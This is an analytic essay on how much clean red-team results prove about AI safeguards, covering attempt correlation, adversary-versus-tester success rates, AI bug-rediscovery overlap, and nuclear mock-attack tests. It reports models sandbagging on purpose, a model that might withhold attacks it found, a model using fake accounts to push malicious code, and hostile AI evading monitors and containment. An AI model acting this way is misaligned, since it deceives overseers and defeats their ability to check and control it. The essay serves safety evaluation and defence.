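The size of the change the designer needs depends on how bad each mistake would be. If trusting a weak safeguard would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a strong one, and the safeguard at first seems equally likely to be weak or strong, the designer needs the change shown in the last column.

Testing for rare failures soon takes an impractical number of attempts. If testers can afford at most 100,000 attempts, a clean result can't halve the odds that a safeguard has a given failure rate once that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger tests of such failures and look for other kinds of evidence. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, and AI agents may make attempts much cheaper. With ten million attempts, the threshold would fall to 1.4 in ten million. But a safeguard that fails once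 in ten million attempts would still fail about once a day against an adversary that made ten million attempts a day.

These calculations are correct, but one of Kaur's conclusions is easy to misread. When a weak safeguard's failure rate is 1 per cent, 520 clean attempts carry 1.4 times as much evidence as 520 attempts with a single success. Both results favour the strong safeguard at that rate, because a weak one would have let through about five attempts and a strong one two or three, so the comparison does not show that a clean result can outweigh a known failure. By Kaur's formulas, the two results favour different safeguards, with the clean result carrying more evidence, only when the failure rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 per cent.

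### What counts as an attempt

The formulas assume that attempts are independent, but in red teaming they rarely are. Test writers often produce many versions of a few basic requests, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each request and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 versions of each request and a correlation of 0.1, 520 attempts give about as much information as 153 independent ones.

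Easily generated attempts therefore add less evidence than the same number of independent attempts would. By this rough correction, a million variations on 20 basic attacks, with the same correlation, provide only about as much evidence as 200 independent attempts.

A skilled attacker's attempts are not independent either, since each builds on what the last one revealed. Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts has completed one trial, and that a second trial requires a different person who starts without the first one's notes. If ten separate campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the success rate of a campaign is 26 per cent. Treating the same work as a thousand independent failed attempts would give a bound of 0.3 per cent.

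A published failure rate may count prompts rather than responses. In 2023 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. It sampled five responses to each prompt but did not publish how many were harmful, so readers couldn't calculate how often a user would receive a harmful response.

The scorer of a red-team test also has to notice when an attempt succeeds. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients or, in red-teaming, attempts. If the scorer misses half of the successes, 300 apparently clean attempts give an upper bound on the success rate of 2 per cent rather than 1.

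### Red teams that would have failed anyway

A clean result is weak evidence that a safeguard is strong if the red team would have failed against almost any safeguard. If a red-team campaign succeeds with probability *q*₁ against a weak safeguard and *q*₀ against a strong one, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the safeguard is weak by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

| Success against a weak safeguard | Success against a strong safeguard | How far one failed campaign cuts the odds of weakness |
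|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9-fold |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5-fold |
| 10% | 5% | 1.06-fold |
| 99% | 90% | 10-fold |

The first two rows are Kaur's examples, and they explain why a high success rate doesn't by itself make a red team informative. A team that breaks nearly everything has shown little about which safeguards are weak. Kaur finds that five failed campaigns by the second team provide slightly less evidence than one by the first. (A caption in the paper puts the difference between these two results at "two orders of magnitude", which is a slip.)

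The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on the ratio of the team's two failure rates. Kaur attributes a red team's value to the gap between its two success rates, and a large gap is usually necessary. But the team in the last row has a gap of only 9 percentage points, and its failure is still slightly stronger evidence than the first team's because it almost never fails against a weak safeguard. The drawback is that nine in ten strong safeguards would not get a clean result from it.

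To learn how often a red team beats weak safeguards, the designer has to test it on safeguards known to be weak. A museum might leave one window unlocked without telling its testers and see whether they find it. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such comparisons but almost never report how often their red teams succeed on them. An AI red team that holds back during tests would make the measurement unreliable. The planted weakness also has to be about as hard to find as the ones the designer is worried about, which is difficult to arrange for weaknesses nobody has thought of.

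A red team may also miss flaws because it doesn't much want to find them. In his textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson calls reviews by people who want a system to pass "essentially useless" compared with those by people seriously trying to break it. He recommends paying for each flaw found or setting up rivalries, as IBM did with teams in New York and North Carolina that tried to break each other's ciphers.

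### The red team's rate and the adversary's

Every bound so far applies to the red team's success rate, but an adversary's success rate against the same safeguard can be very different.

Suppose one route past a safeguard works half the time and every other route always fails. The red team does not know which route works, and uses it in only one of every 1,000 attempts. The team's success rate is therefore 0.05 per cent, and there is an 86 per cent chance that 300 attempts will all fail. If they do, the designer can correctly report an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the red team's success rate, but an adversary that goes straight to the working route will still succeed half the time.

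More attempts would help in this case. With about 6,000 attempts, the red team would have a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once. But if the red team never thinks of the route, as the guard never thought of the loading hatch, it would learn nothing about that route even from a million failed attempts.

To use the red team's success rate to bound the adversary's, the designer needs an assumption about how differently the two search. Suppose the adversary is at most *k* times as likely as the red team to try any given route, and is no better at carrying it out. Its success rate is then at most *k* times the red team's. If *k* is 10, a bound of 1 per cent on the red team becomes 10 per cent on the adversary. In the example *k* is 1,000, so the same 1 per cent bound puts no limit on the adversary. If the adversary might try a route that the red team never would, no value of *k*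 is large enough to satisfy the assumption.

This is Kaur's second condition in a severe form. Kaur points out that a clean test on one set of inputs puts no limit on the rate of harm on another, unless something links the two. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar list, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user requests. The test requests resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. This is unsurprising because the test requests imitate those of attackers rather than ordinary users. Researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks to check whether the test requests resemble them, and Kaur knows of none.

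Anderson compares testing software to natural selection. Rabbits hunted by snakes evolve to be alert but not fast, so how well they survive snakes is a poor guide to how well they will survive foxes.

### A million rare bugs

A defender can also lose to an adversary that searches exactly as the defender does and has far fewer resources. Anderson first made this argument in 2001, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, and gives a later version in *Security Engineering*.

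Suppose a product such as Windows has a million bugs, and each would turn up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Testers will then find about one bug every thousand hours. An attacker with half a dozen staff does 10,000 hours of testing a year and finds 10 bugs. The defender, a government agency with the source code and far more staff, does the equivalent of 100 million hours and finds 100,000. That is a tenth of the total, so the defender has a 10 per cent chance of having found any given one of the attacker's bugs, and about a one in ten billion chance of having found all ten.

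In the 2001 version, the attacker finds one bug, and the defender again finds 100,000, with a 10 per cent chance that the attacker's bug is among them. However, the paper gives the defender only 10 million hours of testing, which would yield 10,000 bugs and a 1 per cent chance. The later version corrects the figures, and the argument is the same either way.

More time helps the defender only slowly. After ten years of testing at this rate, the defender would have found about 63 per cent of the bugs, and reaching 95 per cent would take 30 years, while the attacker kept finding more. Studies of large programs have likewise found that the failure rate falls only in inverse proportion to the time spent on testing. Engineers therefore say that getting a system to run for a million hours between failures takes at least a million hours of testing.

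The example also shows how easily a bad product can pass a test. Suppose the defender repairs all 100,000 bugs it found and then asks a red team for a final 300-hour check. The product still has about 900,000 bugs, but the red team has a 76 per cent chance of finding none of them.

Anderson considers several ways out:

- **Most bugs may be harmless.** If only 1 per cent of them affect security, the attacker needs 100 times as much testing to find a useful one. But the defender's chance of having found that bug first is still only 10 per cent.
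- **One repair may remove many bugs.** If half of them are memory errors of the same kind, a change to the tools that programmers use might eliminate them all.
- **The critical part may be small.** Testers can hope to find every bug in a few thousand lines of code, though not in tens of millions.
- **The defender may respond quickly.** Monitoring and rapid patching limit the damage from bugs that testing missed, provided the first successful attack isn't a disaster.

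The second and third work because they leave fewer places to search. A diligent defender could find nearly all of the 20 flaws in the earlier calculation, but one facing a million flaws has to remove most of them without finding them individually.

### Whether testers find the same flaws

The argument depends on different testers finding different bugs. If the defender usually found whatever the attacker found, its chance of having found a particular bug would be much higher than 10 per cent. Anderson states the assumptions in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*: there are many bugs, they are independent, and testers find them at random.

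Evidence from before AI tools broadly supported him. The think tank RAND studied flaws that their finders had kept secret. According to CyberScoop, other people had found about 5.7 per cent of them after a year and 40 per cent after 14 years. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used different data and put the overall rediscovery rate at 12.7 per cent.

AI has made searches for bugs much more alike. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a software developer, as saying in April that the Linux kernel's security list was getting duplicate reports every day, "something that never happened before". The project's guidance on security bugs is now to treat any bug found with AI as already public, because several researchers tend to find it at once, often on the same day. This helps a defender whose adversary uses the same tools, but it also means that ten red teams with similar tools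 are worth much less than ten independent ones.

Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, measured how much the flaws found by different AI models overlap. They took 95 flaws that AI tools from their company, AISLE, had already found in eight open-source projects. Ten small, inexpensive models searched for each flaw four times, and the researchers told them which files to examine. In the main version of the test, all ten models found 21 of the flaws, and none found 11 others. If the models had searched independently and every flaw had been equally hard to find, we would expect fewer than one flaw in either group, given the models' individual success rates.

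Using different models reduced the overlap a little. Four searches by the best model found 65 flaws, while one search by each of four different models found 68 on average. Forty searches across all ten models found 84. A designer with only these models would have had 40 clean results for each of the remaining 11 flaws, although AISLE's system had already found all 11.

More expensive models can miss flaws in the same way. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave other models three attempts to find each of six flaws linked to Claude Mythos. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 1. Six flaws are too few for a precise estimate, but a designer who relied on Opus 4.7 would have missed five of the six.

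## Whether a red team can stand in for an abler adversary

A designer who trusts a clean red-team result is reasoning that if the red team could not defeat the safeguard, the AI won't be able to either. That follows if five premises are true:

1. The red team is at least as able as the AI at defeating this safeguard.
2. The red team tried its hardest.
3. It had the same options, time and number of attempts as the AI will have.
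4. Its search covered whatever the AI would try.
5. Nothing that matters has changed since the test.

Designers rarely have good evidence for all five premises. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be 59 per cent. The safeguard might still hold if one were false, but the designer would need some other reason to expect that.

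### A red team of equal ability

People can still play the part of a hostile AI for some purposes. *Landmark new METR report*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, describes a red-teamer who spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining he was an evil version of Claude and trying to work out how to set an AI system running there without getting caught. A skilled person with inside access and three weeks to plan may well be a more dangerous opponent than a current model.

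A human expert can stand in for an AI only while the AI is no better than the expert at the task. Once the AI is better, the obvious substitute is the model itself or a copy of it. A copy has the same ability as the adversary and tends to look in the same places, which helps because the designer wants to know what this adversary would find.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's strongest models found weaknesses when they attacked the boundaries around its training systems. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, such models now test the company's containment continually.

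The designer of a safeguard can test any attack that an AI red team reports and fix the weakness, whatever the model's reasons for reporting it. But if the red team reports no attack, the designer has to judge whether the model failed to find one or withheld it. And if the safeguard has to contain a model that is still improving in training, that model may soon be more capable than the version that carried out the test.

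### Whether the red team did its best

Human red teams can fall short for ordinary reasons, such as inexperience and organisational resistance. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China involved in red teaming for generative AI. More than half had less than a year's experience, and interviewees described resistance and inertia in their organisations that made the work less effective. These teams were looking for harm to users rather than playing a hostile AI, but a company may be just as reluctant to hear that its containment has flaws.

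More effort by the red team can greatly change a test's result. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes an AISI study in which the same monitor missed at most 0.5 per cent of harmful actions in standard tests, but up to 23 per cent when the red team prepared its attacks better.

An AI red team can fall short in two further ways. The first is incomplete elicitation, where the testers fail to get the model to show its full ability. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that better prompts, tools and similar additions often improved a model's results as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, and that a few matched a twentyfold increase. If the testers miss such an addition, someone else or the AI itself may find it later.

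The second is sandbagging, where the model deliberately performs below its ability. In 2024 the safety organisation Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test, along with documents saying that the developers would remove the skill if the models scored high. Some models got answers wrong on purpose. The experiment showed that sandbagging was possible, although the models were much weaker than today's and the documents gave them an obvious reason to do it.

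Further training can often restore a model's hidden ability. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the request contained a password. A few good demonstrations of the task were often enough to restore the full ability without the password. In a harder test by AISI researchers in 2025, one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, or "sandbagged", and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Training on a correct demonstration restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement did not prove that a model had been.

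Testers can't use demonstrations to teach a model attacks that no person could devise, but they can check whether an attack works and reward the model when it does. This training strengthens only what the model does at least occasionally, so it can't reinforce the model's best ideas if the model never tries them.

The possibility of sandbagging limits how much a designer can learn, even from a very long test. Suppose an honest red team beats a weak safeguard in 90 per cent of campaigns and never beats a strong one. Suppose also that there is some chance the red-team model is holding back, in which case it fails every time. The table shows how much failed campaigns reduce the odds that the safeguard is weak.

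| Chance that the model is holding back | One clean campaign | Three clean campaigns | Any number of clean campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10-fold | 1,000-fold | No limit |
| 1% | 9-fold | 91-fold | At most 100-fold |
| 5% | 7-fold | 20-fold | At most 20-fold |
| 20% | 3.6-fold | 5-fold | At most 5-fold |

If there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is holding back, the designer learns almost everything they can from the first three campaigns, because a model that is holding back would fail a thousand more as well.

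The designer also has to choose the right row. A safeguard against a hostile AI matters only if the AI is hostile, and a hostile AI has a motive to conceal how it would get past the safeguard. The relevant figure is therefore the chance that a hostile model would hold back in the test, which could be far more than 20 per cent even if the designer thinks hostility is unlikely. This is the most serious objection to using the model as its own red team. AI control appeals to designers because it is supposed to work whatever the AI wants, but here they need to know what the AI wants to interpret the test.

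Developers test their models' goals, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) warned that this might weaken the company's assessment of its model's alignment. The same problem makes good behaviour hard to interpret. During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement.

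A designer could use a different model as the red team, ideally one with no reason to protect the first. If the second model finds an attack that the first did not report, the designer learns of an attack to block and has reason to suspect the first model. This works best if the two models are about equally able and share little training. A weaker model that the designer trusts is easier to find, but it is less able than the adversary it stands in for.

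Human judges may also be unable to tell whether a superhuman red team did its best. Someone who can barely play chess can see that a grandmaster lost, but not whether the grandmaster could have won. Planting weaknesses to see whether the team reports them helps less than usual, because even the hardest ones the judges can devise may be far easier than those the team could find. Judges can also compare the team's score with the trend in earlier models' scores. If the trend suggests that a new model should succeed in 40 per cent of attempts and it succeeds in 15, the judges should investigate, though the trend may have been wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), an assessment of its own models, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

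### Options, time and attempts

A red team usually works to a deadline and a budget, and it must not bribe real employees or damage anyone else's computers. An AI system in use may run for weeks and meet situations the test did not include. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways pre-deployment tests had not captured. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

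The designer can compensate for a red team less able than the adversary by giving the team an advantage. For example, the team might receive a full description of the safeguards, which the adversary would have to discover for itself, or face the safeguards with one layer switched off. Engineers do something similar when they test a bridge with more weight than they expect it to carry.

A bridge engineer knows that 40 tonnes is twice 20, but nobody knows in advance how much extra ability a set of plans is worth. The safeguard's designer can estimate it by testing several generations of model. The figures in this invented example are success rates against the same safeguard.

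| Red team | Without the plans | With the plans |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest model | 2% | 5% |
| Middle model | 5% | 12% |
| Newest model | 12% | 28% |

Here, each model with the plans does about as well as its successor without them. The newest model with the plans can therefore stand in for the next generation, which we would expect to succeed about 28 per cent of the time without them. To guard against that generation, a designer would have to improve the safeguard until this rate was acceptably low.

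The estimate assumes that the plans are worth the same to each generation. A more capable adversary might work out most of the plans itself, so the advantage of having them would shrink as models improved. The 28 per cent figure is also too low if the next generation thinks of something that the newest model would not think of even with the plans.

Switching off a layer of safeguards makes rare failures easier to measure. If three layers each stop 90 per cent of attempts independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. With one layer switched off, one in 100 gets past the other two, so a red team can measure that rate with a tenth of the attempts. To estimate the failure rate of all three layers, the designer then has to assume that the third would still stop 90 per cent of the attempts that got past the other two. An adversary that defeats two layers because it understands the designer's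 thinking may well defeat the third for the same reason.

### Blind spots that the designer and red team share

Red teams began as more than a way to test a finished product. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colour to an early 19th-century Prussian war game in which red pieces represented the enemy. Later military versions were meant to challenge assumptions. For instance, after Israeli analysts wrongly dismissed Arab troop movements in 1973, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view. Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI red teams for concentrating on flaws in a particular model and neglecting the system and organisation around it.

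A red team that shares the designer's assumptions will tend to miss what the designer missed. The two may share a profession, an employer and, increasingly, the AI model they use to help them think. Suppose the designer overlooks 10 per cent of the ways past a safeguard. If the red team also overlooks 10 per cent, independently, only 1 per cent remain unknown to both. If it overlooks half of what the designer overlooked, 5 per cent remain unknown to both.

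A designer could estimate how many ways past a safeguard remain unlisted by using a method biologists use to estimate fish populations. Suppose the designer lists 30 options and the red team, working separately, finds 20, of which 15 are already on the designer's list. The designer has found three-quarters of what the red team found. If the designer has also found three-quarters of all the options, there are about 40, and since the two lists contain 35 between them, about five remain unlisted. But the estimate leaves out any options that neither side was capable of thinking of, because the two lists would be the same even if there were another 100 of them.

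Outsiders may have different blind spots from employees and may notice assumptions that employees no longer question. OpenAI gives the difference in blind spots as one reason for asking other organisations to assess its models. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four of these organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. However, an outsider has little advantage over an employee against a strategy that no person could imagine.

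AI systems can extend the list beyond what people would think of, as they have already done in mathematics and cryptography. Once an AI red team discovers and explains an attack, the designer can add it to the list and usually block it. The designer might also ask several different models to propose attacks without carrying them out, which is cheaper and safer than a full test. Each discovery makes the safeguard stronger, but the designer can't tell from a growing list alone how many options are still missing.

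The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's report, which describes eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe and claims that this analysis is sufficient. The claim rests largely on the company having thought carefully about the possibilities. That is a reasonable basis for action, but it depends on the imagination of the people and models that drew up the list.

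### Changes since the test

A clean result applies to a particular AI, safeguard and setting. Developers can try to extend it by stating which changes it still covers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. Somebody then has to check that each new model is within that scope.

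The usual alternative is to retest whenever the AI reaches a set level of capability. Suppose a designer needs one month to run a test and act on the result. The next table shows how many times more capable than the last tested version the AI could become before the designer has acted on a new test. The safeguard needs at least that much margin.

| When the designer retests | Capability doubles every 24 months | Capability doubles every 4 months |
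|---|---|---|
| At each doubling | 2.1 times | 2.4 times |
| Every year | 1.5 times | 9.5 times |
| Every three years | 2.9 times | 609 times |

Designers can test at fixed intervals if the adversary improves slowly, but testing at set capability levels is much safer if it improves quickly, and this requires a test every four months. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports an outside finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. A test schedule that was adequate last year may therefore be inadequate now.

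This policy works only if the developer notices when a model reaches the next level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered how close Anthropic's models of July 2026 were to automating AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer can reduce this problem by retesting at a level well below the dangerous one.

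Tests also tend to come too late. Developers have often assessed a model when they release it to the public, although their own staff may have used it for months by then. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued that periodically assessing a whole company was much more promising than assessing one model at its release.

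### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

American nuclear power plants have used mock attackers to test their security for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. It covers, for example, their weapons and vehicles and whether an insider helps them, but most of the detail is secret. In a test, the mock attackers try to reach a "target set", a combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor's core.

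The tests exposed a significant weakness at 27 of 57 plants, according to David Orrick, who ran them for the NRC in the 1990s. In 2003 Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that even these tests had been too easy. Plant operators knew the dates long in advance and often added guards or barriers, and the mock attackers had no training in terrorist tactics. Each plant was also tested only about once every eight years.

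The NRC introduced a tougher programme in 2004, with better-trained attackers and laser equipment to score hits, and Congress soon required a test at every plant at least once every three years. Since then, according to the NRC's annual reports to Congress, mock attackers have generally disabled a full target set at no more than a few of the 20 or so sites tested each year. Better defences probably explain some of the improvement, but some may come from plants practising for the test, since they still receive weeks of notice. The NRC considers this notice necessary for safety and for arranging a second set of guards.

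Critics have questioned nearly every premise of the comparison except the attackers' basic ability. In 2004 the nuclear industry chose the security company Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the plants, so a team that broke in might embarrass its own employer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replied that it supervised the exercises and set standards for the attackers.

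The Department of Energy runs separate tests at its weapons sites. Its inspector general reported in 2004 that guards at the Y-12 site in Tennessee had seen computer simulations of the planned attacks before a 2003 test. In July 2012 three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through Y-12's fences and reached the building where it stores enriched uranium. A security camera had been broken for months, and guards were used to false alarms. The activists were much less able than any mock attacker, but the defences they met were not working as planned.

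In 2006 the GAO reported that NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft of the design basis threat after the industry objected. The GAO said this made the threat appear to depend on what plants thought they could reasonably defend against rather than on what terrorists might do. NRC rules also excuse plants from defending themselves against enemies of the United States, such as a foreign government's forces, and leave that defense to the military. Passing is therefore evidence of how a plant would fare against an attacker of the stated size and strength, but not against an abler one.

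An AI developer could copy the useful part of this by stating exactly which adversary a passed test covers. The nuclear case is easier, though, because the NRC can hire former soldiers who are probably as capable as most terrorists, and terrorists' abilities don't double every few months. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it will be hard to make its structured safety arguments as rigorous as those for nuclear power or aviation, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. Even in the nuclear case, nobody knows how well the mock attacks predict real ones, because there has been no comparable armed assault on an American nuclear power plant.

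### A low risk that depends on limited capability

In its August report, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. The report's most important claim was that the models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. If that is true, the absence of evidence of a hidden hostile aim is reassuring, because signs of one would probably have come to light. Otherwise, the company might have found no evidence even if the models had such an aim. Anthropic acknowledges that the models might have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes.

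In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or the models' training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

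The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the company removed nothing, and its comments did not change their conclusions.

Limited capability is a good reason to think a model is safe today. But it is the reason most certain to weaken as models improve, and safeguards would then have to take its place. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening.

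Safeguards might have to become much more reliable as models become more capable, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile, a hostile model has a 1 per cent chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe if nothing stops it, and the safeguards have a 50 per cent chance of failing against a model that capable. The overall risk is 0.05 per cent. If a later model has a 50 per cent chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2.5 per cent. To return to 0.05 per cent, the developer would need safeguards that failed only 1 per cent of the time, and a red team able to test them against a model more capable than any it had faced before.
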